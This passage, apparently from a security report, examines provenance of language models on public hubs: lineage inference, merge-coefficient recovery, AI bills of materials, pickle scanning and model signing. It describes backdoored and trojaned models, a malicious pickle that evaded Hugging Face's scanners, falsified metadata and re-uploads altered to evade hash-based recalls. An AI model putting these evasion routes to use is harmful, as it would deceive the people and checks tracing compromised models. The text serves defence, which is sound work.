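Software can infer some of the missing information from other files. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation (such as fine-tuning or merging) were empty. Their software predicts missing entries from a model's tags and the setting names in its configuration file. It identified the model type correctly 97.7% of the time and the intended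 task 91.3%.

The study started from models with known parents and filled in how each child was made, so these accuracy figures don't measure how well the software finds a model's parent. Filling in this information increased the number of derivation chains the study could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. The method is useful when honest publishers leave fields blank, but a dishonest publisher controls both the tags and the configuration file and could falsify either.

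The weights are harder to disguise. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, so a small distance between two models suggests they are related. Distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* therefore also calculates a score that should move steadily in one direction during fine-tuning. In one comparison of layer types, the score did so consistently only in the dense layers (ordinary weight matrices), so a method that used the wrong layers could identify the child as the parent.

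Comparing every pair of models on a hub would take a great deal of computation. The 2.75 million repositories that Lan and colleagues examined form about 3.8 trillion pairs. *TensorDex* instead compares small fingerprints of the weight matrices. But similar matrices do not necessarily indicate shared ancestry. For four matrices taken from one Qwen model, the best matches for compression came from four different models.

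Merges are a particular problem because they have several parents. Ajibode and colleagues warn that methods based on a graph of parents and children become unreliable when models are merged. An investigator who suspects particular components can do better by using the merging formula, looking for the coefficients that minimise

‖(θ_merged − θ_pre) − Σᵢ λᵢΔθᵢ‖²

In the three-weight example at the start, task arithmetic changed the base model by (0.24, 0.12, 0). The task vectors of A and B, (0.6, −0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8, −0.1), reproduce this change exactly with coefficients of 0.3 each. If no coefficients came close, the merge would probably contain another component, or the builder would have used a method such as TIES that does more than add task vectors. This check follows from the arithmetic, but the studies above did not test it, and it works only if the investigator has the right candidates.

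### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the parts of a program. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) does the same for a model. It can record, in machine-readable form, the base model, training datasets, licence, known limitations and links to related files.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The AIBOMs scored an average of 54.3 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7.

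| Category | Maximum points | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Name, version, licence and description | 20 | 82% |
| Model card, including datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% |
| External links | 10 | 68% |

These averages add up to about 57 points, and penalties for missing fields account for the rest of the difference. Most models' scores are inflated, since every model got at least 28 points for the first two categories before penalties. Almost every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 had a meaningful one. Datasets appeared in 39% of AIBOMs and a safety-risk assessment in 10%.

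The generator software probably caused some of the gaps. Intended use and six other model-card fields were missing from all 97,940 records, although some publishers had probably described what their models were for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may affect which fields appear.

Even a perfect score would not show that anyone could trace a backdoor through a model's ancestry, because none of the fields that Erfan and colleagues measured records the parent model. An AIBOM generated after publication also repeats whatever the publisher wrote. Erfan and colleagues describe systems that avoid this by creating the record during training. AIBoMGen signs an AIBOM that includes hashes of the data and model, and others use secure hardware to show that a particular process ran. These methods make the history harder to falsify, but a training run on poisoned data would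 get an equally valid record.

### What hubs scan for

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time somebody changes the repository. Its *Pickle Scanning* page describes two scans, one with the antivirus program ClamAV and one that lists the functions a pickle file would call, without running them. ClamAV doesn't detect pickle exploits, and the company warns that the second scan isn't foolproof.

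Hugging Face also shows results from outside scanners. Its *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI describes a product that catches exploits in pickle and other file types. Its *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog explains that code inside a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code does. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced a partnership with Hugging Face and support for more tools that look for unsafe model files.

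All these scanners look for malware or dangerous code, not for backdoors in the weights, and even a clean result doesn't prove that the code is safe. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the company uploaded a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face and no scanner caught it. The file could load a different, attacker-controlled model from the internet. A signature on that file would be valid even though the user ended up running other weights.

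The safetensors format blocks this route because it stores only numbers and a description of their layout, not executable code. CoSAI suggests that organisations could ban pickle files altogether. But safetensors protects only the weights file. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in a popular library for image generators that let a malicious repository run code on any computer that loaded it. Safetensors also offers no protection against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

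### When the attacker signs the component

An attacker with an account can sign a trojaned component in a few minutes, and the signature will be valid. An honest developer may also sign a fine-tuned model without knowing that its parent had a backdoor. Signing detects neither case, and a "Signed" badge could do harm if users mistook it for a safety check.

CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But its claim that signatures make producers immune to accusations of negligence goes too far, because a signature on a trojaned component would be good evidence of who released it.

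Signatures are most useful after somebody has found a backdoor by other means. Investigators can then use the signature to trace the component to an account or build system and look for other models from the same source. Tracing works best against a company, an employee or an established publisher. An attacker who signed with a throwaway account loses little when others stop trusting it, though a builder can refuse components from accounts with no history.

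Signed merge records also help with recalls. If the medical model turns out to have a backdoor, a hub could search the records for the model's hash to find every merge that used it, then search for the hashes of those merges, and so on. It could warn the owners within hours. Without the records, the hub would have to rely on the incomplete lineage information or compare weights. An attacker could re-upload the component with one weight slightly altered, which would give it a new hash, so the hub would also need to look for near copies.

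Some descendants may be safe because merging diluted the backdoor. The merge record would show each component's coefficient, which could help the hub decide which models to test first. But the signatures on all these models would still be valid after the recall, so a builder who checked only signatures would keep using the component.
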